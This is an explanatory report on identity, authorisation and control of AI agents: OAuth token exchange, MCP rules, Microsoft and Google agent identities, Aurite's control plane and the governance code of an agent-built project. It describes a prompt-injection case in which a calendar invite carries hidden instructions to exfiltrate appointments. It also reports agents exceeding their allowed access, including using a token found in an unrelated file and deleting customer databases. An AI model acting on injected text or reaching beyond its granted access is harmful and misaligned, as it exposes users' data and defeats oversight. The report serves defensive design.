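*RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way for a program to trade one token for another. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program itself. It also specifies which service it needs to call and with what scope.

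Jones and colleagues call the arrangement delegation if the new token identifies both the person and the program, and impersonation if it identifies only the person. Under impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the program from Priya, so the log entry is the same as for a borrowed login, although the token may still have a narrow scope and expire soon. The authorisation server decides which kind of token to issue, so a company that wants both names in its logs has to configure the server to issue delegation tokens.

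Suppose Priya asks the agent when she is free on Thursday. The agent calls a calendar server, which fetches her appointments from the company's mail system. The request needs three tokens.

| Field | Token A, from Priya's sign-in | Token B, for the calendar server | Token C, for the mail system |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`, the person | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| `act`, the program acting for her | None | The agent | The calendar server, then the agent |
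| `aud`, the audience | The agent | The calendar server | The mail system |
| `scope` | `calendar:read` | `calendar:read` | `events:read` |
| `exp`, the expiry | After an hour | After ten minutes | After one minute |

The agent receives token A when Priya signs in. It sends token A and its own actor token to the authorisation server, which returns token B. The calendar server checks token B and then makes a similar exchange to get token C. In token C, the `act` field has one program nested inside the other:

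```
"act": {
  "sub": "calendar-server",
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the program now acting, and the inner entry identifies the one that acted before it. The mail system can therefore log that the calendar server read the appointments on Priya's behalf, at her agent's request.

However, under the standard, the mail system may use only the outer entry when deciding whether to allow the request. The inner entry is informational. If the company wants to keep this agent out of certain calendars, it has to enforce this at the calendar server or when the authorisation server issues the token.

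The standard also doesn't require each token to be narrower than the one before, which Tallam's rule for delegation would require. To enforce that rule, the authorisation server would have to determine that `events:read` in the mail system allows no more than `calendar:read` did, which it can't do from the names alone. Otsuka and colleagues say limits on delegation are hard to enforce partly because there is no shared vocabulary for scopes.

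Revocation has a similar gap because an exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens. Revoking token A does not automatically revoke B or C. With the lifetimes in the table, B could stay valid for up to ten minutes afterwards.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the calendar server has no token C and instead uses its own password for the mail system, which gives it access to every employee's calendar. The agent sends Priya's valid token B but requests the finance director's appointments. Unless the calendar server checks whether Priya may see them, it fetches them using its own access, and the mail system returns them because it trusts the server.

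The calendar server is then a confused deputy. Token C prevents this because the mail system finds Priya's name in the token's `sub` field and applies her permissions, so it refuses to return the director's appointments.

The calendar server might also just forward token B to the mail system. This would work only if the mail system accepted tokens meant for other services. Any service that received one of Priya's tokens, such as a restaurant-booking tool, could then use it to read her appointments. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the logs may show forwarded requests as coming from a source other than the server that forwarded them.

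The same guide describes an attack that exploits a person's earlier consent. Suppose an outside provider stores the appointments and identifies the calendar server by a single fixed ID. Priya approved that ID once, and the provider stored a cookie in her browser so it does not ask again. An attacker registers a program with the calendar server and sends Priya a link. When she clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The calendar server then sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access to her calendar.

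The calendar server can stop this by showing Priya its own consent page for each new program, with the program's name, before sending her to the provider. MCP requires servers that connect to outside services in this way to show this page.

### What MCP requires

MCP has used OAuth since at least its March 2025 revision, in which Model Context Protocol (2025) already describes an OAuth 2.1 login. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July. In OAuth's terms, the program that runs the agent is the client, and the MCP server is the service that checks the token. For Priya's calendar, the process has five steps:

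1. The client calls the calendar server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the scope it needs and the location of details about its authorisation server.
2. The client opens Priya's browser at the authorisation server. Its request includes a `resource` field with the calendar server's address.
3. Priya approves, and the client receives an access token.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the calendar server checks that the authorisation server issued it for this server.
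5. If Priya later asks the agent to move a meeting, the server refuses again and replies that the action needs `calendar:write`. The client then requests a new token with the wider scope.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits a server from forwarding the client's token to another service. The server must use a separate token for that service, as the calendar server does with token C. But the rules don't specify how to get that token, and RFC 8693 is not among the standards they build on. A company can therefore follow the MCP rules even if the agent's name never reaches the mail system or its logs.

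Authorisation is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the client are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead. An agent with access to the command line may be able to read those credentials, much as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file.

Developers also choose the scopes. Otsuka and colleagues complain that an agent that has logged in to an MCP server gains access to all its tools. Under the July revision, a server can avoid this by requiring a different scope for each tool or even for particular arguments. But separate scopes are optional, so a developer could cover reading and deleting appointments with a single scope. If the server does not specify a scope in its first reply, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum,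 but a careless developer might include every scope.

The fifth step makes least privilege harder to maintain. When the client requests `calendar:write`, it also requests its earlier scopes again so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, presents this as support for long tasks whose needs change. But the rules include no step for giving up a scope, so an agent that needed to move one meeting may still be able to move others after it has finished.

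Companies can also reduce the number of consent screens. An MCP extension released in June lets a company's login service grant access to every approved server when an employee signs in, according to a developer's blog post, rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). The company, not Priya, then decides which servers her agent can use.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Many companies use Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts, for employee logins. Microsoft launched Entra Agent ID at its Build conference in 2025 to give agents accounts in the same directory. According to Microsoft, each agent identity has a permanent ID and a display name, and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

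Each agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the agents, which have no passwords or keys of their own. If a company runs five sales agents from one blueprint, an administrator can disable all five or withdraw a permission from them at once. But someone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably act as any of the five. Microsoft therefore recommends separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams.

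Microsoft sets out how a token's fields differ according to whom the agent is acting for.

| Field | Agent acting for Priya | Agent acting as itself | Agent with its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `azp` or `appid`, the program acting | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| `oid`, the account in whose name it acts | Priya | The agent | The agent's user account |
| `idtyp`, the type of account | `user` | `app` | `user` |
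| Permissions | `scp`, delegated by or for Priya | `roles`, granted to the agent | `scp`, delegated to the agent |

Some agents need a user account because services such as email accept only user accounts. A service that read only the `idtyp` field would mistake such an agent for a person, so it also has to check the newer fields that mark agents. According to Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China, the account's activity appears in the logs under user events, and an investigator has to check a separate property, `agentType`, to see that an agent was involved.

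Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains that the agent acts for Priya by combining her token with one that its blueprint has obtained. The resulting token identifies both Priya and the agent. The exchange uses an older OAuth method instead of RFC 8693. The agent can't show Priya a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve permissions on the blueprint in advance. All the blueprint's agents can inherit those permissions, so an agent may start with permissions that only another agent needs.

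Tokens can also last longer than a task requires. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation, for an agent acting as itself, is valid for eight hours and five minutes, while a token in one of Jones and colleagues' examples lasts 60 seconds. To limit access more tightly, a company can create a temporary agent identity for one task and delete it afterwards, but this adds an unpredictable delay. Microsoft advises against doing this for every meeting or document because the directory isn't built for such volumes.

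In Microsoft's Agent ID, agents still can't use single sign-on, and Microsoft acknowledges that the usual process for asking an administrator to approve a permission "doesn't work correctly" for them.

### Google's rules on which tools an agent may reach

Google also gives agents identities and lets administrators write rules about which tools each identity may use. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes rules that either allow or deny access, and a denial overrides any permission. The gateway that handles an agent's outgoing traffic enforces these rules through a service called Identity-Aware Proxy, which was still in preview when Google published *What's new in IAM*.

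A rule lists one or more agents and a condition. To let Priya's agent read her calendar, an administrator could write an allow rule with this condition, assuming the tool is called `read_calendar`:

```
destination.agent_registry.mcp_server.tool.name == 'read_calendar'
```

A second rule could deny any tool whose `destructive_hint` is true. This would also cover tools that a developer adds later. But the labels come from the MCP server, and the rule would not block a mislabelled deletion tool.

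Rules can also cover destinations the company has not registered, by checking the web address and the type of request. Such a rule could have blocked the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway if the agent's traffic had passed through the gateway.

Google's list of conditions doesn't include the arguments of a call or the person the agent is acting for. So a rule can let an agent use a refund tool, but it can't set a $75 limit or treat Priya differently from the finance director. The service behind the tool has to check Priya's permissions. For business limits, Google Cloud offers the semantic policies written in English rather than IAM rules, which it calls "static".

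Google's protection against stolen tokens is stronger than MCP requires. Each agent has a certificate and must prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief would need the key as well as the token.

### Standards in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues judge that the standards for proving a program's identity are ready for use, while those for delegation work for one step but not for longer chains. The nested `act` field in RFC 8693 can record a chain of any length, but relying on that record means trusting the authorisation server that issued the token. If Priya's agent hands part of a task to another company's agent, the other company may have no reason to trust her company's server, and no widely used format lets it verify each step for itself.

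The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received proposals on both problems. One draft, called AIMS, combines OAuth with proof of identity from the hosting platform. In the version Otsuka and colleagues examined, the security section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to identify the acting program in different kinds of token. Auth0, another login provider, puts the agent in the `act` field, while Microsoft uses `azp` or `appid`, so a service that accepts tokens from both has to handle both formats. Auth0 has adopted the proposal, although it is only an individual's draft. The April version was due to expire on 1 November unless McGuinness renewed it.

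The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, has addressed how an agent can get consent when the user is no longer at the screen. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method in which the agent sends a request to the login service, which asks the user for approval on their phone and then issues a token. These researchers object that people cannot approve requests as fast as agents can make them. The method could still work for occasional high-risk actions.

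NIST has not yet issued guidance on agent identity. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans a practice guide with working examples, and Booth and colleagues list OAuth, MCP and several identity standards as candidates for it. By November, the centre had published a summary of the responses to its February paper but was still collecting comments and using feedback to plan the project, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The first phase will exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's agent that contacts a company's website.

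### A valid token for an unintended action

A valid token does not show that Priya wanted a particular action. Suppose an outsider sends her a meeting invitation with hidden text instructing the agent to email next week's appointments to an outside address. The agent reads the invitation while checking her calendar for Thursday. If it follows the instruction and has permission to send email for her, every token it uses will be valid, and the log will record that it acted on her behalf.

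Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most fundamental gap in agent identity. Better credentials don't close it, because they prove who is acting and with what authority, and both are correct in this case. Otsuka and colleagues question whether cryptography could ever prove intent.

Defenders of narrow permissions can accept all of this and reply that permissions limit the damage when other checks fail. With only `calendar:read`, the agent could read Priya's appointments, but it could not email them, delete a meeting or open a calendar closed to her. The limit holds even if nobody detects the attack, or if the harmful instruction comes from a user whom an attacker has deceived, as in Anthropic's internal exercise.

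Limiting permissions helps less when an attacker can misuse tools that the task needs, as Tiffany and colleagues' tests showed for lists of permitted tools. If Priya asks the agent to email her free times to a client, it needs permission to read her calendar and send email, and the attacker needs the same permissions. A rule about recipients or a check on intent would then have to stop the attacker's message.

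A company could narrow permissions further by asking Priya to approve each new scope only when the agent needs it. But every request interrupts her, and frequent requests may cause the same approval fatigue as in Claude Code.

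## Aurite's control plane: identity proved by the platform, and what the design costs

Before a login service issues a delegated token that names Priya's agent, the agent must prove its identity. A key stored in a file is weak proof because anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. Someone also has to create the key in advance, which works poorly for agents that exist only for a single task. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control plane (software that manages other programs) in which the computing platform confirms each agent's identity. The control plane also checks every action the agent submits against a policy and keeps a signed record of the decision.

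Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which sells the system. The system was running in a few private pilots in August 2026. The paper is a design report without measured outcomes, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the system stops or how many harmless ones it blocks.

The design has five parts: discovering agents and their actions, proving their identity, deciding what they may do, recording the decisions, and checking what the agents are made of. Oswal and Cadeddu count the first four as running, although only half of discovery is connected. The fifth exists only as separate tools for developers, so if somebody replaced one of an agent's software libraries with a malicious version, the control plane would still identify the agent and approve its permitted actions.

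### How a program proves what it is

The paper follows a customer-support agent that emails a summary to someone outside the company. The agent needs an identity before it can ask permission to send the email. Aurite uses workload identity, in which the platform identifies a running program from properties the program cannot choose. It builds on SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each program a name. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) uses the example `spiffe://demo.example.com/service/agent-service`.

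SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues a credential:

1. A helper program starts on the machine and proves to a central server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it submits an identity document, which the server verifies with AWS.
2. The server sends the helper the list of programs registered for that machine, with the properties each must have, and signs a certificate for each one.
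3. The agent's program starts and asks the helper for its certificate. It doesn't present a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request and looks up facts about it, such as the account it runs under.
5. If the facts match an entry on the list, the helper gives the program its certificate and the matching private key.

Another program on the same machine can't obtain the certificate just by claiming the agent's name, because the facts come from the operating system. Aurite's credentials expire within minutes, while those in Red Hat's demonstration last an hour. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the latest individual version of the AIMS draft, recommends short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking credentials one by one. It also prohibits giving the language model access to credentials, so that a prompt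 injection can't make the model use or reveal them. An IETF working group had adopted the draft by September.

Oswal and Cadeddu write that nobody provisions anything by hand, but somebody still has to register each kind of program and the properties it must have. Copies of a program can also share an identity. *Agent identity and access management*, a post on the software vendor Solo.io's website, gives the example of four copies of a trading agent that run under one account and so have the same SPIFFE name. If one of them made a bad trade, nobody could tell which one from the name alone.

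The agent presents its certificate when it connects to the control plane, and both sides prove they hold the right private keys. The control plane takes the agent's identity from this connection and ignores any name in the message, because an agent could give another agent's name. However, many companies route traffic through proxies that end one encrypted connection and open another. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the agent's identity may be lost at the proxy, in which case the agent has to sign its requests separately.

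### One email through the control plane

The model chooses the tool `send_email` and writes the recipient, subject and text. Before sending the email, the agent's program asks the control plane for permission. Aurite's code inside that program first removes details that the rules don't need. A companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), gives an example of such a request.

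| In the agent's request | What the policy engine receives |
|---|---|
| Recipient: `Jane.Doe@Customer.COM` | The domain `customer.com` |
| Subject: "patient 778812 discharge summary" | Nothing |
| Size of the text: 2,048 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Attachments: codes identifying two files | The number of attachments, 2 |

The policy engine evaluates the company's rules, which are written in Cedar, the policy language AWS uses. A rule that permits emails to `customer.com` would allow this one. If no rule permitted the email, the engine would deny it.

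Removing the details protects the patient but limits what the rules can cover. A company can restrict which domains its agents email, but it can't write a rule about the subject line, because the policy engine never receives it. Checking what the email says would require a separate step, perhaps a classifier on the agent's side.

During the same request, the control plane checks a stop switch. If an operator has stopped the agent, the control plane refuses its next action even though its credential is still valid. Without the switch, an agent that acted once a second could take 300 more actions before a five-minute credential expired. The switch can't recall an email the agent has already sent. The lookup has to be fast because the control plane does it on every request.

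The decision then goes back to the agent's program, which either sends the email or doesn't. The control plane therefore makes the decision but relies on code beside the agent to enforce it. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that the design offers no defence if an attacker controls the agent's process. Even without an attacker, an agent that can run shell commands might contact the email server directly, much as the PocketOS agent contacted Railway. The company could prevent this by keeping the email server's password in a separate connector, as *Runtime Control for AI Agents* proposes.

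### Actions that nobody has defined

Aurite can't know in advance which actions its customers' agents will attempt, because the customer supplies the tools, and the agent's model chooses among them and writes the arguments. A programmer can list everything an ordinary program does by reading its code, but can't do the same for an agent. If Aurite used a fixed list of actions, a customer whose agent needed to refund orders would have to wait for a new release that added refunds.

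Aurite instead lets each customer define its own actions. If the support agent tries to refund an order before anyone has defined refunds, the control plane refuses the attempt and records it. An operator can use the record to find the gap in the company's rules, then define the action and write rules for it. Until someone does, the agent can't issue refunds, so the method depends on operators who review the recorded attempts promptly and don't simply approve them all.

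Aurite's record of unknown actions has one row for each type of action instead of one for each attempt, because an agent may retry a refused action many times. It stores the names of the arguments but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive. Aurite still refuses the action if it fails to record it.

This kind of discovery works only for agents that request permission. An agent that an employee set up without telling anyone will never appear in the list. To find these agents, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the agents in a company's code with the programs actually running and the credentials in use. A running program that holds a credential but matches no known code would be worth investigating. Aurite has written a library that scans code for agents, but the running system doesn't call it yet.

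### A record the customer can check

The control plane writes every decision to a ledger. Each entry contains a short code, called a hash, that is computed from the previous entry and changes if anyone alters that entry. The control plane also signs each entry with the customer's own key, which stays inside a key-management service. Changing or deleting an old entry therefore breaks the chain, unless someone also recalculates the hashes and re-signs every entry after it.

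A customer can export the ledger and check it with a separate program, without using Aurite's systems. In a dispute, the customer then doesn't have to rely on Aurite's word about what its own system did. The export also has to indicate whether it is complete, since entries may be missing even if all those present are valid. Oswal and Cadeddu say they had to fix an earlier version that could report an export as complete without establishing that it was.

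The signature doesn't prevent someone at Aurite with access to both the database and the signing service from rewriting the ledger and signing it again. A customer could detect the change by comparing an earlier export with the current ledger, so customers need to export regularly. *AIREP* (2026), which proposes a format for such records, also warns that a key holder can sign a false report. The control plane records its decision but not the result, so the entry for the support agent's email shows that the agent had permission to send it, but not whether it was sent.

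The ledger stores a hash of the original request, but not the patient's name or the subject line. The hash is calculated on the agent's side, and an auditor who obtains a copy of the request can check whether it matches. The control plane can't verify the hash because it never receives the full request. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, the request gives only the size of the email's text, so the hash wouldn't reveal whether somebody had substituted different text of the same length.

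A hash also doesn't hide data that is easy to guess, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out about a similar system. Someone who knew the rest of the request could recover the six-digit patient number by trying each of the million possibilities until the hash matched.

### What it costs to run

The design's first drawback is that each action must wait for a message to travel to the control plane and back, for the policy engine to evaluate the rules, and for the ledger to store the entry. Oswal and Cadeddu give no timings, but Beshane measured a comparable process in a prototype that ran on a single Apple computer, handling four requests at a time.

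| What happens before the caller gets an answer | Median delay |
|---|---|
| The engine evaluates the policy | 0.001 ms |
| It also writes and signs a record, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms |
| It also waits until the disk has stored the record | 16 ms |

Almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the disk. Without that wait, a crash just after the answer could leave an action with no record. Records must also be added to the chain one at a time, so requests queue. The delay was about 4 milliseconds with one request at a time and 32 milliseconds with eight at a time. The prototype never stored more than about 245 records a second at this setting. If each agent acted once every ten seconds, about 2,400 agents would reach that limit.

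Sixteen milliseconds is short compared with the second or so that Ge's checking models took. But Beshane's policy was a simple text-matching rule, and the timings leave out the network and any separate key-management service, so Aurite's delay is probably longer. Oswal and Cadeddu consider queueing each decision and signing it shortly after answering the agent. They treat this choice as a security decision because, although it would be faster, someone with access to the queue could alter an entry before the control plane signed it.

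The second drawback is an extra component, called a sidecar, that runs beside every agent to obtain and renew its credentials. Each agent also needs a registration entry and changes to how the company deploys it. Oswal and Cadeddu call this their largest obstacle to adoption and consider it unavoidable. But some of it may be avoidable, because SPIRE needs only one helper per machine, and under the SPIFFE standard a program can request credentials from that helper directly. Aurite hasn't yet built this into its own code for agents.

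The third drawback is that the control plane is fail-closed, so agents that can't reach it can't take any action that needs its permission. A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows how far such a failure can spread. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a central service checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added faulty code to this service two weeks earlier, but the code had never run. A policy change with blank fields then triggered the fault, and the service crashed around the world. Most regions began to recover within 40 minutes, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage disrupted orders and payments at Ventrata, among other companies.

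Google promised to make the service fail open, so requests would go through even if a check broke. Oswal and Cadeddu reject this for agents because the rules would then apply only when nothing was wrong. The two positions differ partly because the checks prevent different harms. Letting a customer exceed a quota for an hour does little harm, while an agent without rules could make payments that nobody can recover. A company could also choose for each action, for example letting agents read public documents during an outage but not send money.

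The fourth drawback is the work of integration. Oswal and Cadeddu compared two agents that did the same job, one with the control plane and one without. The governed agent needed several times as much code and more computing resources. Most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent needs only a small fraction of the extra work, but a company with a single agent would do all the initial work without the later savings. Oswal and Cadeddu don't report the number of lines or hours, so a company can't use the comparison to estimate a budget.

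### The verifier that checked nothing

Aurite's control plane includes a background program that is supposed to recheck the ledger's signatures and links. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their system "verified nothing for fifty days while reporting ready". Development began in May 2026 and the paper is dated 25 August, so the fault lasted roughly half of that period. They found similar faults elsewhere, including a list of alerts that no program ever evaluated.

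The components reported a healthy status because they had found no errors, which would also be true of a component that did no work. A better status report would give the number of entries checked and the time of the last successful check. A verifier that had checked zero entries while the ledger grew would then be noticeable on the first day. Engineers can also plant an entry with a bad signature in a test copy of the ledger and confirm that the verifier raises an alarm. Similarly, trying a forbidden action would reveal that Microsoft's toolkit was running without any policies loaded.

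Tests can have this problem too. Oswal and Cadeddu describe 49 test assertions that compared automatically generated rules with an older, hand-written version. The rules determined which data may leave the agent. When the team deleted the old version, the tests began comparing the generated rules with themselves, so they always passed. The team replaced them with expected values written by hand.

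Another of the team's tests did catch a real fault. Aurite's code was supposed to remove identifying details from file paths, but it left `patient-record-778812` unchanged because it recognised only numbers and codes that stood alone. The test found the leak because it searched everything the code sent out for the sensitive value, not just the field where the value was expected. The team then changed the code to drop the last part of every path, so a company can't write a rule that depends on a file's name or type.

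### When simpler checks are enough

Oswal and Cadeddu accept that checks inside the agent's own program are simpler, faster and sufficient when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions that can be listed in advance, works within one organisation's systems without involving outside parties, and will never need to have its actions proved to anyone outside the organisation.

An agent that sorts a company's internal support tickets into ten categories would meet all three conditions. The email agent would fail because it writes to people outside the company. A coding agent with a command line fails the first condition even if only its owner uses it, since it can run almost any command.

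The conditions leave out how much damage an agent could do. An agent with only two actions, one of which deletes customer records, could meet all of them. A check inside its program might usually be enough, but the developers who maintain the agent could weaken it by mistake, a risk Oswal and Cadeddu raise about such checks. A separate approval step in the database would add protection without requiring the whole control plane.

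## A twelve-week software project: how much of the code was governance

Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent under Aurite's control plane needed several times as much code as one without it, but they gave no line counts. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues at Purdue University, 2026) gives counts for a different kind of project, in which one experienced engineer directed coding agents for 12 weeks and read almost none of the code they wrote. He relied instead on tests, automatic checks and written rules, which took up nearly three times as many lines as the product.

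The engineer is a software engineering professor and one of the paper's authors. The agents were Anthropic's Claude. The product makes slides and course readings accessible to people with disabilities, for example by adding text descriptions to figures. Many US public universities faced a federal deadline of April 2026 for this work. Commercial services charged about $3 a page, while the new system processes one of the professor's slide decks in about a minute for about $1.

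The study draws on 88 field notes that the professor wrote during the project and on 18,662 commits (saved sets of changes to the code). The project cost about $60,000: $50,000 for the professor's salary, $6,000 for cloud hosting, $2,000 for calls to OpenAI's and Google's models, and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions. Research grants paid the salary, and the US National Science Foundation funded the study.

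### What the 1.16 million lines contain

The product has 420,000 lines of code. The material that supports and checks it comes to 1.16 million lines, or 2.75 times as much.

| Part of the supporting material | Lines | Compared with the product code |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic analyses, which test the code by running it | 405,000 | 0.96 |
| Documentation that agents refer to | 247,000 | 0.59 |
| Static analyses, which examine the code without running it | 238,000 | 0.57 |
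| Tooling | 162,000 | 0.39 |
| Agent infrastructure | 110,000 | 0.26 |

Any serious product needs much of this work. The dynamic analyses include more than 13,000 test methods in C# alone. A careful human team would write many of the same tests, and would also have to check that the converted documents meet the accessibility standard. Human teams use static analyses too, though the agents are probably the reason this project has 577 of its own in addition to the standard ones.

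The agent infrastructure is the part most clearly due to the use of agents. The project's controls on agents include a register of the agents at work and a queue that keeps them from all running tests on the same machine at once. The ratio of governance code to product code is 2.75 if everything is counted as governance, 1.8 without the dynamic analyses, and about 0.26 if only the agent infrastructure is counted.

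Davis and colleagues define governance broadly as any mechanism that keeps agents productive while limiting the harm from their failures to an acceptable level. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* distinguishes technical controls, which help to meet a governance goal, from the subset that can allow, deny, delay or change an action during execution. A test suite is a technical control, but a change that fails the tests can still go through unless other software blocks it. The professor's project had several such blocks, including one that ran before each commit.

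The total may also leave out some governance code. The professor restructured parts of the product so that agents could no longer make certain mistakes, and that code presumably counts as product code.

Most of these controls check code before it becomes part of the product. They don't check live actions such as refunds, so the 2.75 ratio can't be used to estimate how much work it would take to control a refund agent.

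Lines of code are also a weak measure of human effort when agents write them. The professor had written about 100,000 lines in his career before generative AI, and this project produced about sixteen times as many in 12 weeks. The paper doesn't report how he divided his hours between controls and features. His field notes offer a hint: 35 of the 88 are about controls, and another 20 are about changes to the software's structure. But he wrote a note only when something seemed worth recording, so the notes may leave out much of the routine work on features.

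### How failures became controls

Davis and colleagues call their account of the project "governance conversion". Agents change code so quickly that the same kind of mistake soon recurs. An engineer then has to decide whether the mistake is an isolated bug or a sign that a rule or structure is missing. If something is missing, the engineer can add a control that detects the mistake or change the structure so agents can't make it. Later agents work within tighter limits until their speed exposes another kind of mistake, and the process starts again.

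The project averaged about 220 commits a day, far more than one person could review carefully. If agents had broken a rule in only one commit in 1,000, they would still have broken it about 19 times during the project.

Some components of the software were not supposed to use others directly, and enforcing this rule was a recurring problem. The professor first used a crew of agents to audit the code for violations. As the code grew, it no longer fit into an agent's context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the professor divided the audits into zones. But the audits were expensive, their results varied from run to run, and violations accumulated.

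The professor concluded that the agents had no lasting description of the structure they were supposed to protect. He created a catalogue that listed each zone's folders, boundary type and applicable checks. The auditing agents first used the catalogue to decide what to read. Then, zone by zone, the professor replaced the agents with ordinary software that used the same catalogue. Exact rules could replace a model's judgement once the necessary facts were available as data, much as a Rego rule in ACS can decide a case when the relevant fact is in a field.

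A second problem was that agents lacked information about which rules applied to the files they were about to change. They made plausible edits, failed a check and then had to repair the work. The later the check came, the more of the original context they had lost. They usually fixed the errors eventually, but wasted time and tokens.

The professor used the project's models of its own structure to tell agents the rules in advance. For example, when an agent is about to change the files that read PowerPoint slides, software looks up the rules that govern those files and adds only those rules to the agent's instructions. The later checks remain in place because an agent can still ignore an instruction.

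When a mistake got past a control, as often happened, the professor added another. He eventually had 14 controls for errors in how a coordinating agent worked with its subagents.

A refund limit is different because a company knows about it before the agent starts work. Davis and colleagues argue that fast-moving agents also need many controls that nobody can fully specify in advance. The database deletions fit this argument, since Replit separated its databases, and Railway added a delay to its API, only after an agent had destroyed a customer's data. The professor later applied the first project's lessons from the start of two smaller projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. Early progress was faster, but new kinds of failure still appeared.

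The method also requires the authority to make changes. The professor could change any part of his project, but an engineer in a large company may notice a recurring failure and be allowed to fix only the latest instance. PocketOS, for example, could have restricted its own agent, but only Railway could add the delay.

The paper has no comparison project with weaker controls, so it can't show how much the controls contributed. It covers one expert, who also helped interpret his own notes, and it doesn't count the faults that reached users. Some users reported documents that passed accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning, and the professor later built his own checks based on the accessibility standard. His salary may also understate the burden of the work, because Davis and colleagues report that long work sessions and "obsessive tool use" strained his health and personal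 relationships.

### How other teams divide their effort

Figures on how teams divide their time between controls and features are scarce. The most specific comes from OpenAI, where a small team spent five months building an internal product entirely with Codex. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the engineers used to spend every Friday, or 20% of the week, cleaning up the agents' poor code. They then wrote their standards into the project as rules, and agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. The 20% measures the time lost to missing controls, and Lopopolo doesn't say how long the team spent building the new ones.

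Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines for just under $20,000 in model use. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he writes that most of his effort went into the agents' environment, including the tests and feedback. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so he added stricter checks on each commit. He switched off Claude Code's permission requests and, for security, ran each agent in a container, an isolated environment. His effort therefore went mostly into getting a working compiler, and much less into limiting the damage an agent could do.

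OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, but independent interviews had a similar finding. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. They found that effort was shifting from writing code to reviewing it and evaluating how agents behave, though they didn't measure hours. The researchers come from several universities and the Chinese technology company Tencent.

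Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined eleven agent systems, most of them coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps, and its developers report benchmark results in the same range as those of much larger systems. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the code in the larger systems serves safety, user experience and extensibility, but they don't give a separate total for safety. User interfaces and other clients make up about three-fifths of one system, OpenCode, so user-facing features may account for much of the difference in size.

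Surveys show how many companies have controls, which is only indirect evidence of what they spend on them. In Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot*, 88% of engineering leaders said they needed a governed system for AI work, and 19% said they had built one. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 managers and executives in which 21% of companies had a mature system for governing agents, while about 75% planned to use agents within two years. Atlassian sells software for managing engineering work and Deloitte sells advice on governance, so both benefit if companies believe they are behind.

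There is a similar shortage in testing. *AlphaEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, includes a survey of 27 AI companies connected to a startup accelerator. In 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task. Only three had structured test data with an automated evaluation pipeline. Meanwhile, a survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel found that the share of agent users whose agents had write permission had risen from 52% to 90%, with no consensus on how to monitor them. Notion and Vercel both sell software to such users.

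Practitioners also rarely name governance as their main difficulty. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of survey respondents ranked technical performance as their biggest challenge and 3% ranked governance first. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. The governance category covered matters such as fairness and accountability, while security was in another category. Gifts from Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported the research.

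The interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may have controls without writing much code for them. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access, and others used a sandbox. These teams need far less control code than the professor did because their agents can do less. The amount of control code is therefore a poor guide to how safe an agent is.

### Why controls are easily underfunded

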